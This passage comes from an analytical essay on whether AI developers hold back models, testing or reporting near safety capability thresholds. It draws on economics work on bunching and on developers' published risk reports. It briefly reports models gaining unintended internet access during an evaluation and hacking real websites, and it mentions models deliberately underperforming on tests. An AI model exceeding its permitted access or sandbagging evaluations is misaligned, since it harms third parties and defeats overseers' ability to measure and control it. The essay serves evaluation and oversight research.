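Studies of bunching, such as the one of Pakistani taxpayers, avoid this problem by using many cases. But only a few published reports cover AI thresholds, and each developer measures something slightly different.

Anthropic's behaviour also fits poorly with an attempt to hide a crossing. It told METR in writing that it might have exceeded the factor of 2, and let METR publish its disagreement. It had little to gain from concealment, since crossing the threshold would have triggered few new measures. Three months later it declared that it had met the threshold, based partly on forecasts.

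More troubling, METR found in its reviews of both the February and August reports that Anthropic's presentation made a crossing look less likely. The survey's framing, its selective follow-up, the miscounted answer and the phrase "less than 2" all had this effect. If these were random mistakes, we would expect some to make a crossing look more likely. However, METR was looking for understated risks, so it may have been less likely to notice or mention overstated ones.

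The August report also contained bad news for Anthropic. Axios reported that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

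Developers also make testing mistakes unrelated to thresholds. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation, and in three incidents hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only after events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. Because a company can miss this much by accident, a flawed survey is weak evidence that it weakened its testing on purpose.

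A developer that wanted to avoid crossing a threshold could also change the threshold instead of testing weakly. Mowshowitz expects developers to do this, or find some other way to ignore the event, if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless. If a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold, Mowshowitz expects them to act as though it had crossed. If this is right, the pressure would show up more in the wording of thresholds than in test scores. Anthropic's record fits this fairly well, since the company revised its AI research threshold several times but also reported results uncomfortably close to it.

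### Safeguards applied before proof

Some developers have applied stronger safeguards before anyone had shown that a model had crossed a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. In a trial described in Anthropic's February 2026 report, Opus 4's results were technically below the threshold.

In the trial, people had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Experts from the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25 percent and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63 percent, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had set its ASL-3 threshold at 2.8 times, which would have required a score of 70 percent. Every plan also contained mistakes serious enough to make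 it fail.

Anthropic treated the uncertainty in these results as a reason to apply the safeguards to Opus 4, though it could have used the results to argue that the model did not need them. The score for Opus 4 had a margin of error of 13 percentage points, so the improvement could have been between about 2 and 3 times, even ignoring uncertainty in the other group's score. Deloitte's staff had also found that the model substantially increased risk in parts of the process. In July 2025, OpenAI similarly applied its safeguards for High biological capability to ChatGPT agent, a system that could carry out tasks on the web, without definitive evidence that the system had reached that level.

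These decisions are good evidence that developers don't generally test weakly to avoid safeguards, but they are weaker evidence about expensive thresholds. In the earlier example, a developer that would have to pay 20 for a crossing stopped testing once the chance of finding one reached 15 percent. If it had already built most of the safeguards and had only 5 left to pay, it would keep testing until the chance reached 60 percent. With less than 3 left to pay, it would have no reason to stop.

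Developers can also apply safeguards that impose little burden without first proving that a model is dangerous. Biology filters affect relatively few customers, while a trial that could settle the question may take months. Applying the filters can then be less burdensome than showing that the model doesn't need them.

OpenAI's handling of Astra is stronger evidence, because reaching the Critical threshold had worse consequences for the company. After Astra got a perfect score on one cyber test, OpenAI built a harder one that revealed more of the model's ability, so its testing seems to have become more demanding near the threshold. But OpenAI had already restricted work on Astra by the time it published the harder test's results, so a bad result may have done the company little further harm.

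If cheap safeguards remove the motive for weak testing, that motive should be strongest for models that a developer still keeps under lighter safeguards. Anthropic's February report gives some scores for these models. On two long virology tasks, each with a threshold of 0.80, their highest scores were 0.76 on one and 0.635 on the other. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the 0.76 as its best of five attempts, so more attempts could have raised that score but not lowered it. Bunching would produce scores just below the threshold, like 0.76, but 0.635 is well below it. Claude Sonnet 4, which also stayed under the lighter safeguards, improved people's scores in the weapons-planning trial by a factor of only 1.70.

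Applying safeguards early can also reduce later testing. Anthropic did not repeat the planning trial or Deloitte's expert testing for Opus 4.6, and its February report used the Opus 4 results. Opus 4.6 was going to have ASL-3 safeguards whatever the result, so skipping the tests saved effort without weakening its protection. But Anthropic then had older evidence about how much its newest model could help someone plan an attack, which would matter for deciding whether the model needed stronger safeguards.

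## What a threshold test misses if progress or effort is damped, and how to check

The record from 2025 and 2026 doesn't prove that thresholds damped progress, testing or reporting, but a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed. How much it would matter depends on which of the three it affected.

### If models improve more slowly

If a developer limits a model's real ability, an ordinary test still measures that model correctly. A model that never learned much about pathogens, for example, should score low on questions about them. The mistake is to use a series of such scores to forecast the next one.

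Suppose a model scores 94 against a threshold of 100, and ability grew by only 6 units over the past year, instead of 12, because the developer was holding back. Extending that trend puts the crossing a year away. If the restraint ended today, growth at the full pace would bring the crossing in six months. It could come much sooner if the developer had kept collecting data, chips and better methods. One large training run might then recover all 6 units lost to restraint, and with 2 more units from two months of growth at the full pace, a model finished two months from now would score 102.

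Restraint might end because a competitor pulls ahead, because safeguards are ready, or because the developer redefines the threshold. Past scores do not predict any of these. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that a capability forecast is sound only if the forecaster tracks everything that makes models better, including computing, data quality and new algorithms. An outsider who could see a developer accumulating chips and data while scores stayed flat would have some reason to suspect stored-up progress, but not proof, because the returns to more computing might have fallen.

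### If tests or reports flatten

If testers try less hard near a threshold, the result will be too low, and even the developer won't know the correct one. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can establish a lower limit on a model's abilities but not an upper one. They note that when other researchers repeated Meta's cybersecurity tests, better tools alone raised the score from 5 to 71 percent, even on a single attempt.

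The motive to stop testing early is strongest just short of a threshold, so the error could be close to zero for older models and large for a model near the threshold. Checking the test on safe models would then give developers false confidence in it. If testers instead always underestimated capability by 5 units, developers could discover this on older models and correct for it by moving the cutoff from 100 to 95.

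If a developer damps only the results it reports, it still knows the true result and can protect the model accordingly, but regulators, customers and other developers plan around the wrong figure. In August 2026, for example, readers of Anthropic's public report learned that its acceleration was below a factor of 2, but not that one of its indicators implied 1.97.

In the earlier example of understatement, a reported result just under 100 could come from a model at 99 or one at 105, and safeguards designed for the first might be too weak for the second.

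### How much a flat curve hides

Krugman's curve lets us quantify this loss of information. Suppose an economist estimates the fundamental from an exchange rate reading that may be off by 0.005, or about half a percent. The error in that estimate is roughly the error in the rate divided by the slope of the curve. The slope is close to 1 far from the edge and falls to 0 at the edge.

| Fundamental's distance from the point of intervention | Slope | Error in the fundamental, no trend | Error in the fundamental, upward trend of 10% a year |
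|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.008 | 0.015 |
| 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.028 | 0.063 |

When the economist wants to measure a distance of 0.02, the error of 0.028 is larger than the distance itself. Dividing by the slope only approximates the error, but the full curve gives a similar answer. A rate that appears to be 0.002 below the ceiling is consistent with any distance from zero to about 0.04. An upward trend, which matches AI more closely, more than doubles the error near the edge.

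Averaging many readings helps, but the economist would need about 27 times as many independent readings to locate the fundamental as precisely at 0.02 as at 0.30. AI testers can't rely on averaging if their tools are weak, because ten runs with the same weak tools will all fall short for the same reason.

With a perfect reading of the exchange rate and knowledge of the curve, the economist could work out the fundamental exactly. The curve rises all the way to the edge, so each exchange rate corresponds to exactly one fundamental, however flat the curve is. Someone who didn't know about the band would assume that the rate and the fundamental were equal, and at a distance of 0.02 would put the fundamental about 8 percent too low.

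Nobody knows the corresponding curve for an AI threshold. Its slope would depend on how testers and managers react to the threshold, which is what we want to find out. If each unit of real ability near the threshold raised the measured score by only a fifth of a unit, a test with an error of 1 unit would locate real ability only to within 5 units.

### When two abilities give the same reading

Expected intervention can hide even more when it improves what people are measuring. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) considers a company's board that uses the share price to decide whether to replace the chief executive. Suppose a replacement would add 20 to the company's value, and the board wants one only if the company would otherwise be worth less than 100. Traders who know how good the chief executive is will allow for this. A price of 110 could then mean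 that the company is worth 110 as it is, or that it is worth 90 and traders expect a replacement.

Even a price with no noise in it can't settle which is true. The board also needs its own information, which in this example must be accurate to within 10 in either direction, half the value of the intervention. If it is less accurate, the board cannot always act as it would if it knew the truth. If it is only just accurate enough, the market may still settle into a pattern in which the board replaces chief executives too often. The problem doesn't arise where intervention lowers the price, because each price then has only one meaning.

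Goldstein told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that bank rescues face the same difficulty. Regulators wait for a bank's share price to fall very low before they step in. If traders expect a rescue, the price stays up, and a bank that badly needs help may not get it.

Something similar could happen if a regulator judged AI models by how often people misused them. A weak model and a dangerous model with good filters might both have few recorded incidents. If the regulator then relaxed the filters because incidents were rare, it would be responding to the effect of its own policy. Testing a version of the model without safeguards, as Anthropic does for biology, avoids this problem because that version's score should keep rising with ability.

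### What a long calm proves

Calm readings are also poor evidence that no jump is coming. The Swiss floor lasted 40 months before the central bank dropped it. If the chance of that had been the same every month, an observer after 40 quiet months could have ruled out, with 95 percent confidence, only a monthly chance above about 7 percent. At 7 percent, the floor would still have been more likely than not to end within the next year.

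AI developers provide far fewer readings. If five models in a row stay below a threshold, the next could still have up to a 45 percent chance of crossing it, by the same calculation. The calculation also assumes that this chance is constant, but it rises with each model as ability improves.

### Counting models on either side of a threshold

Economists' standard check for manipulation at a cutoff is to compare how many cases fall just below it and just above it. In *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, McCrary (2007) made this a formal test and applied it to two kinds of vote. He found no clear jump at 50 percent in the number of elections to the US House of Representatives, where parties can hardly fine-tune the result. But in votes inside the House, where members can trade favours and track who kept a promise, bills were 2.6 times as likely to pass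 by one or two votes as to fail by one or two.

McCrary had 16,917 elections and 35,052 House votes. To see how many AI models such a test would need, we can use the formula for its standard error. If about *a* cases lie within the chosen window above the cutoff and *b* within the same window below, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio between the two sides is

√(4.8/*a* + 4.8/*b*)

If models were twice as common just below a threshold as just above it, we would need about 350 models close to the threshold for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If they were five times as common below, we would still need about 105, partly because bunching leaves so few models above the threshold. *Kernel Choice Matters for Local Polynomial Density Estimators at Boundaries* (2023) notes that this scarcity can weaken the test when manipulation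 is large. If we ignored it, we would wrongly conclude that 58 models were enough instead of 105.

*Testing continuity of a density via g-order statistics* (Bugni and Canay, 2021) describes a simpler test that needs fewer models. It uses only a fixed number of those nearest the threshold. Without manipulation, each should be about equally likely to fall on either side. If we look only for an excess below the threshold, we need about 55 models when they are twice as common just below it as just above, and about 13 when they are five times as common.

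Even 13 is more than the record can provide. A developer's models usually rise past a threshold once, and the model nearest the threshold is either below or above it, so each crossing supplies roughly one coin toss. Four crossings are well documented, if we count the two precautionary biology decisions of 2025 and the two declarations of 2026. Even if the nearest model had been below the threshold all four times, that would happen by chance one time in sixteen.

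More cases will accumulate slowly. If three developers each had three thresholds and crossed each one, or its replacement, every two years, there would be 13 crossings after about three years and 55 after about twelve. By then, the tests and thresholds would probably have changed too much to compare.

Counting individual test scores instead of threshold crossings gives a larger sample, since a developer may report a dozen scores for one model. But those scores aren't independent, and a decision may depend on several of them together. *Manipulation Testing in Boundary Discontinuity Designs* (Bugni, Crippa and Restrepo, 2026) develops a test for cutoffs that combine several scores, such as a scholarship that requires minimum grades in both mathematics and English. The test groups the cases nearest the boundary by which part of it they are close to, then checks whether each group splits about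 evenly between the two sides. Grouping matters because an excess below one part of the boundary can cancel an excess above another. For AI, grouping might reveal that developers hold down virology scores but not chemistry scores, though it would also divide an already small sample.

All these counts can reveal manipulation only if it runs mainly in one direction. McCrary imagines teachers who fail some students who would benefit from summer lessons and pass an equal number whom the lessons would harm. The distribution of scores stays smooth even though the teachers have changed many of them. An AI developer might produce the same smoothness by treating one model as dangerous before the evidence is clear and understating the danger of another, which adds one case to each side of the threshold.

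Imprecise control over training also blurs any jump at the threshold, and gradual slowing like that in Krugman's model produces no jump at all. A density test therefore suits notches but could miss most other damping. Bugni and colleagues caution that failing to find a jump doesn't rule out manipulation, and that finding one doesn't prove intent.

Bunching estimates, like those from Pakistani tax returns, measure how large a response is as well as whether there is one. Researchers fit a smooth curve to the cases well away from a cutoff, extend it across the cutoff and count how many more cases lie just below than the curve predicts. The size of that excess shows how far people moved. With AI models, random variation would hide this excess. If the curve predicted two models just below a threshold, four or more would appear there by chance about 14 percent of the time.

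### Testing the same model twice

Even a clear pile-up would not show whether developers had held back their models or only their results. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how a second measurement can distinguish the two. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 industrial plants that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. At plants under the ordinary system, auditors reported 73 percent of readings for airborne particles as between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit, and only 7 percent as above it.

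When independent technicians measured the same chimneys, usually within a few weeks, only 19 percent of readings fell in the narrow range below the limit and 59 percent were above it. The auditors had fabricated much of the compliance they reported. Some had probably not measured anything, since an audit often cost less than taking the readings would have. On their own, the auditors' figures could also have meant that plants were cleaning up just enough to comply, or that regulators had set a limit most plants could narrowly meet.

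Repeat testing also needs far fewer models than a density test, because each model is compared with itself. Suppose two tests of the same model typically differ by 3 units for reasons unrelated to a threshold, and developers understate ability by 5 units. Five or six models would then usually be enough to show the gap. To show that the gap is larger near thresholds than elsewhere, we would need six or seven models near thresholds and as many elsewhere. Developers release that many within a year or two.

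For the comparison to work, the outside testers have to set each model's elicitation budget, meaning the staff hours, computing, number of attempts and tools, before they know how close the model is to a threshold. Otherwise a change in the score could reflect a change in effort. But a budget that suits last year's models may be too small to bring out what this year's can do, so testers also need to make a second, open-ended attempt for the safety decision and should report the two results separately. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* also recommends rerunning evaluations as tools and training methods improve, so that old results are not relied on for too long.

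Evaluators can get different information by comparing a model's score on an ability that has a threshold with its scores on abilities that don't. If its general ability predicts a biology score of 98 and it scores 93, somebody may have held the score down. A single shortfall is weak evidence, though, because developers have different priorities and abilities don't grow evenly. Redwood Research similarly notes that models that deliberately underperform might fall below the trend set by earlier models, but that many trends are too irregular for this to prove much.

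The two checks are most useful together. If the biology score is 5 units lower than expected and outside testers recover those 5 units, the developer under-elicited or under-reported. Its internal records would show which. If strong outside testing doesn't recover them, the model is really weaker in biology, possibly because the developer held it back in training. Only the developer's training decisions could then show whether the threshold was the reason.

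### Warning margins

Developers can also design thresholds so that damping does less harm, most obviously by acting at a warning level below the threshold. The gap between the two has to cover how much ability may grow before the next test, how far elicitation may fall short and how inaccurate the test may be. If ability grows by 1 unit a month, developers test every three months, elicitation may miss 5 units and the test may be off by 2, the warning level should be 10 units below the threshold (3 + 5 + 2).

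Damping of real ability makes the first of these figures misleading. If developers had been growing at half their unrestrained pace, the growth between tests estimated from their records would be 1.5 units instead of 3, and a sudden catch-up could exceed 3. It is safer to base the margin on how fast ability could grow than on how fast it has grown recently.

Google DeepMind's first safety framework, from 2024, tied its tests partly to inputs. It aimed for a test each time effective computing power grew sixfold, which would be about every ten months at ninefold growth a year, or about every five months if progress were twice as fast. Tests on this kind of schedule become more frequent as progress speeds up, provided the developer counts improvements in algorithms correctly. The framework also called for tests after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training that follows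 a model's main training.

Margins rely on some milder ability appearing well before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can guarantee this. The gap might be smaller than expected, so a model could cross it between tests, or a third factor might produce both abilities at the same time. More frequent tests help with the first problem but not the second.

Wide margins also have a drawback. In the example, a 10-unit margin brings safeguards in ten months early. If the warning level triggers expensive measures, it becomes a new threshold, and any damping will move to it. It is better for the warning level to trigger more testing and preparation, and for the threshold to trigger the expensive measures. Developers would still have a small reason to stay below the warning level, since thorough testing is more likely to find that a model has crossed the threshold.

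### Triggers based on forecasts

A threshold can also apply when a developer expects to cross it, as Anthropic's AI research threshold does. This gives people time to prepare, but the policy then depends on trends that damping may already have distorted. Forecasts are also harder to check than test results, particularly when the developer keeps the evidence confidential.

A forecast can also turn out wrong because people act on it. Suppose a company expects its next model to reach 104, slows down in response and ends up at 99. The forecast will look like a false alarm, and managers may take the next one less seriously. Bond and colleagues mention a similar problem that Ben Bernanke and Michael Woodford found in monetary policy. If a central bank responds to inflation forecasts, there may be no forecast that stays correct after it responds. A developer could reduce the confusion by forecasting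 what would happen if it did not slow down. But if it then did slow down, nobody could check the forecast directly.

Forecasters also don't have much of a record to rely on. Barnett and Thiergart worry that there may not be many generations of models before dangerous ones arrive. We would need about 15 forecasts to distinguish a forecaster who is right 80 percent of the time from one who is right half the time. With one new model every two months, that would take two and a half years. A forecast is therefore a better reason to start safeguards early than to delay them.

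### Graded safeguards

Bunching happens because the burden jumps at one point. Suppose the burden in the earlier example instead rose evenly from 0 at an ability of 95 to 20 at 105. Each unit of ability would add 2 to the burden but be worth 10, so the developer would have no reason to stop in this range. If training costs rose with ability, it might aim slightly lower throughout.

The effect on honesty is larger. Understating ability by a unit still carries an expected penalty of 4, but it now reduces the burden by only 2, so it is never worthwhile. With the single jump, it was worthwhile for any model up to 5 units over the threshold. Spreading the same burden out therefore removes the motive to understate without raising the penalty for being caught. If the developer spread the burden over less than 5 units, each unit would add more than 4 and the motive would return.

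Some safeguards, however, can't be applied gradually. A developer can add monitoring or limit customers in steps, but it either pauses a training run or doesn't. Graded rules also burden models below the old threshold, and they may be too gentle if the danger rises suddenly, for instance when a model first becomes able to guide someone through a whole attack.

Expert opinion only partly supports more steps. The experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed mostly rejected a single threshold for unacceptable risk, rating it −0.67 on average on a scale from −2 to 2. But when asked whether there should be more than two tiers of risk thresholds, a quarter neither agreed nor disagreed. One of the questions that divided them most was whether capability thresholds should decide when development pauses.

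Reporting can be graded even where safeguards can't. A developer that had to place its acceleration in one of several bands, such as 1.5 to 1.75 or 1.75 to 2, would have given readers much more information in August than "less than 2" did. Each band would have its own edge, but crossing one would change only what the developer reports.

### Undisclosed cutoffs

Another way to prevent bunching is to announce the threshold and its consequences but keep secret the exact test score that counts as a crossing. Suppose an outside body draws the score at random between 95 and 105. Each unit of ability in that range then adds 10 percentage points to the chance of triggering the burden of 20, which adds 2 to the expected burden. A developer that cares about the average burden would behave as it does under the graded safeguards. But the full safeguard still takes effect all at once, so this method also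 works for a pause.

*Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices* (Bond and Goldstein, 2015) studies governments that use stock prices to decide when to help companies. A government sometimes does best to commit to relying less on prices, because its reliance makes them less informative. For similar reasons, it may do best to limit its transparency. For AI, committing to less reliance would mean not letting any single score decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, although this would slow the response when that score is right.

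A developer that writes and runs its own tests can't keep the cutoff secret from itself, so an outside body would have to set it. Secrecy also conflicts with verification, which the surveyed experts wanted more than anything else. An outside body under political or commercial pressure could quietly move a cutoff that nobody else had seen. To prevent this, it could deposit the cutoff with a third party before testing, publish it after the decision and draw a new one for the next model. The public could then check each decision, but only afterwards. A vague cutoff that the developer interprets for itself has the disadvantages of secrecy, and the public can't check the decision even afterwards.

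### What outside testers would need

Outside testers can provide the second measurement that most of these checks need. The Gujarat experiment suggests that it matters how they are assigned and paid. For half the plants, Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had independent technicians repeat a random fifth of their readings without warning. In the second year, they also linked auditors' pay to accuracy.

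Under this system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant had met a limit. The plants then cut their pollution, and the dirtiest plants cut it most. Some false reporting continued, as auditors placed 39 percent of particle readings just below the limit, while the technicians found 14 percent there. The changes were all introduced at once, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered most.

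Copying the whole package for AI would be difficult. Random assignment requires several organisations that can test the most advanced models well, and few exist. Surprise checks require permanent access, which increases the risk that someone will steal a model or leak confidential methods. Thorough tests take weeks, so the developer may have to wait or release the model without them. A central fund is probably the easiest part to copy, since developers could pay into it in proportion to their size.

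Outside testers also need to be skilled. According to Barnett and Thiergart, tests for misuse are convincing only if the testers are better at drawing out dangerous abilities than attackers would be. Testers may be able to outperform amateurs, especially if they can use versions of the model without safeguards and train them further, but outperforming hostile governments is much harder. A weak outside test could do harm, because people trust a low score from an independent body more than one from the developer.

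In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish the assumptions behind their safety arguments, including that elicitation was adequate, and that independent experts review them. Against damping, the most useful declarations would be the developer's budget, its stopping rule and the results that would count as a crossing, all published before testing. The developer could not then stop early or retest only its high scores without breaking a public promise. Barnett and Thiergart would also halt development of high-risk systems whenever the assumptions lacked adequate support. They think many of the assumptions can't yet be justified, so a strict version of their rule could stop much of today's development.

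Companies have been less enthusiastic than others about outside involvement. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, private-sector participants gave an average rating of 0.5 to the idea that a company should notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold, compared with 1.33 among all other participants.
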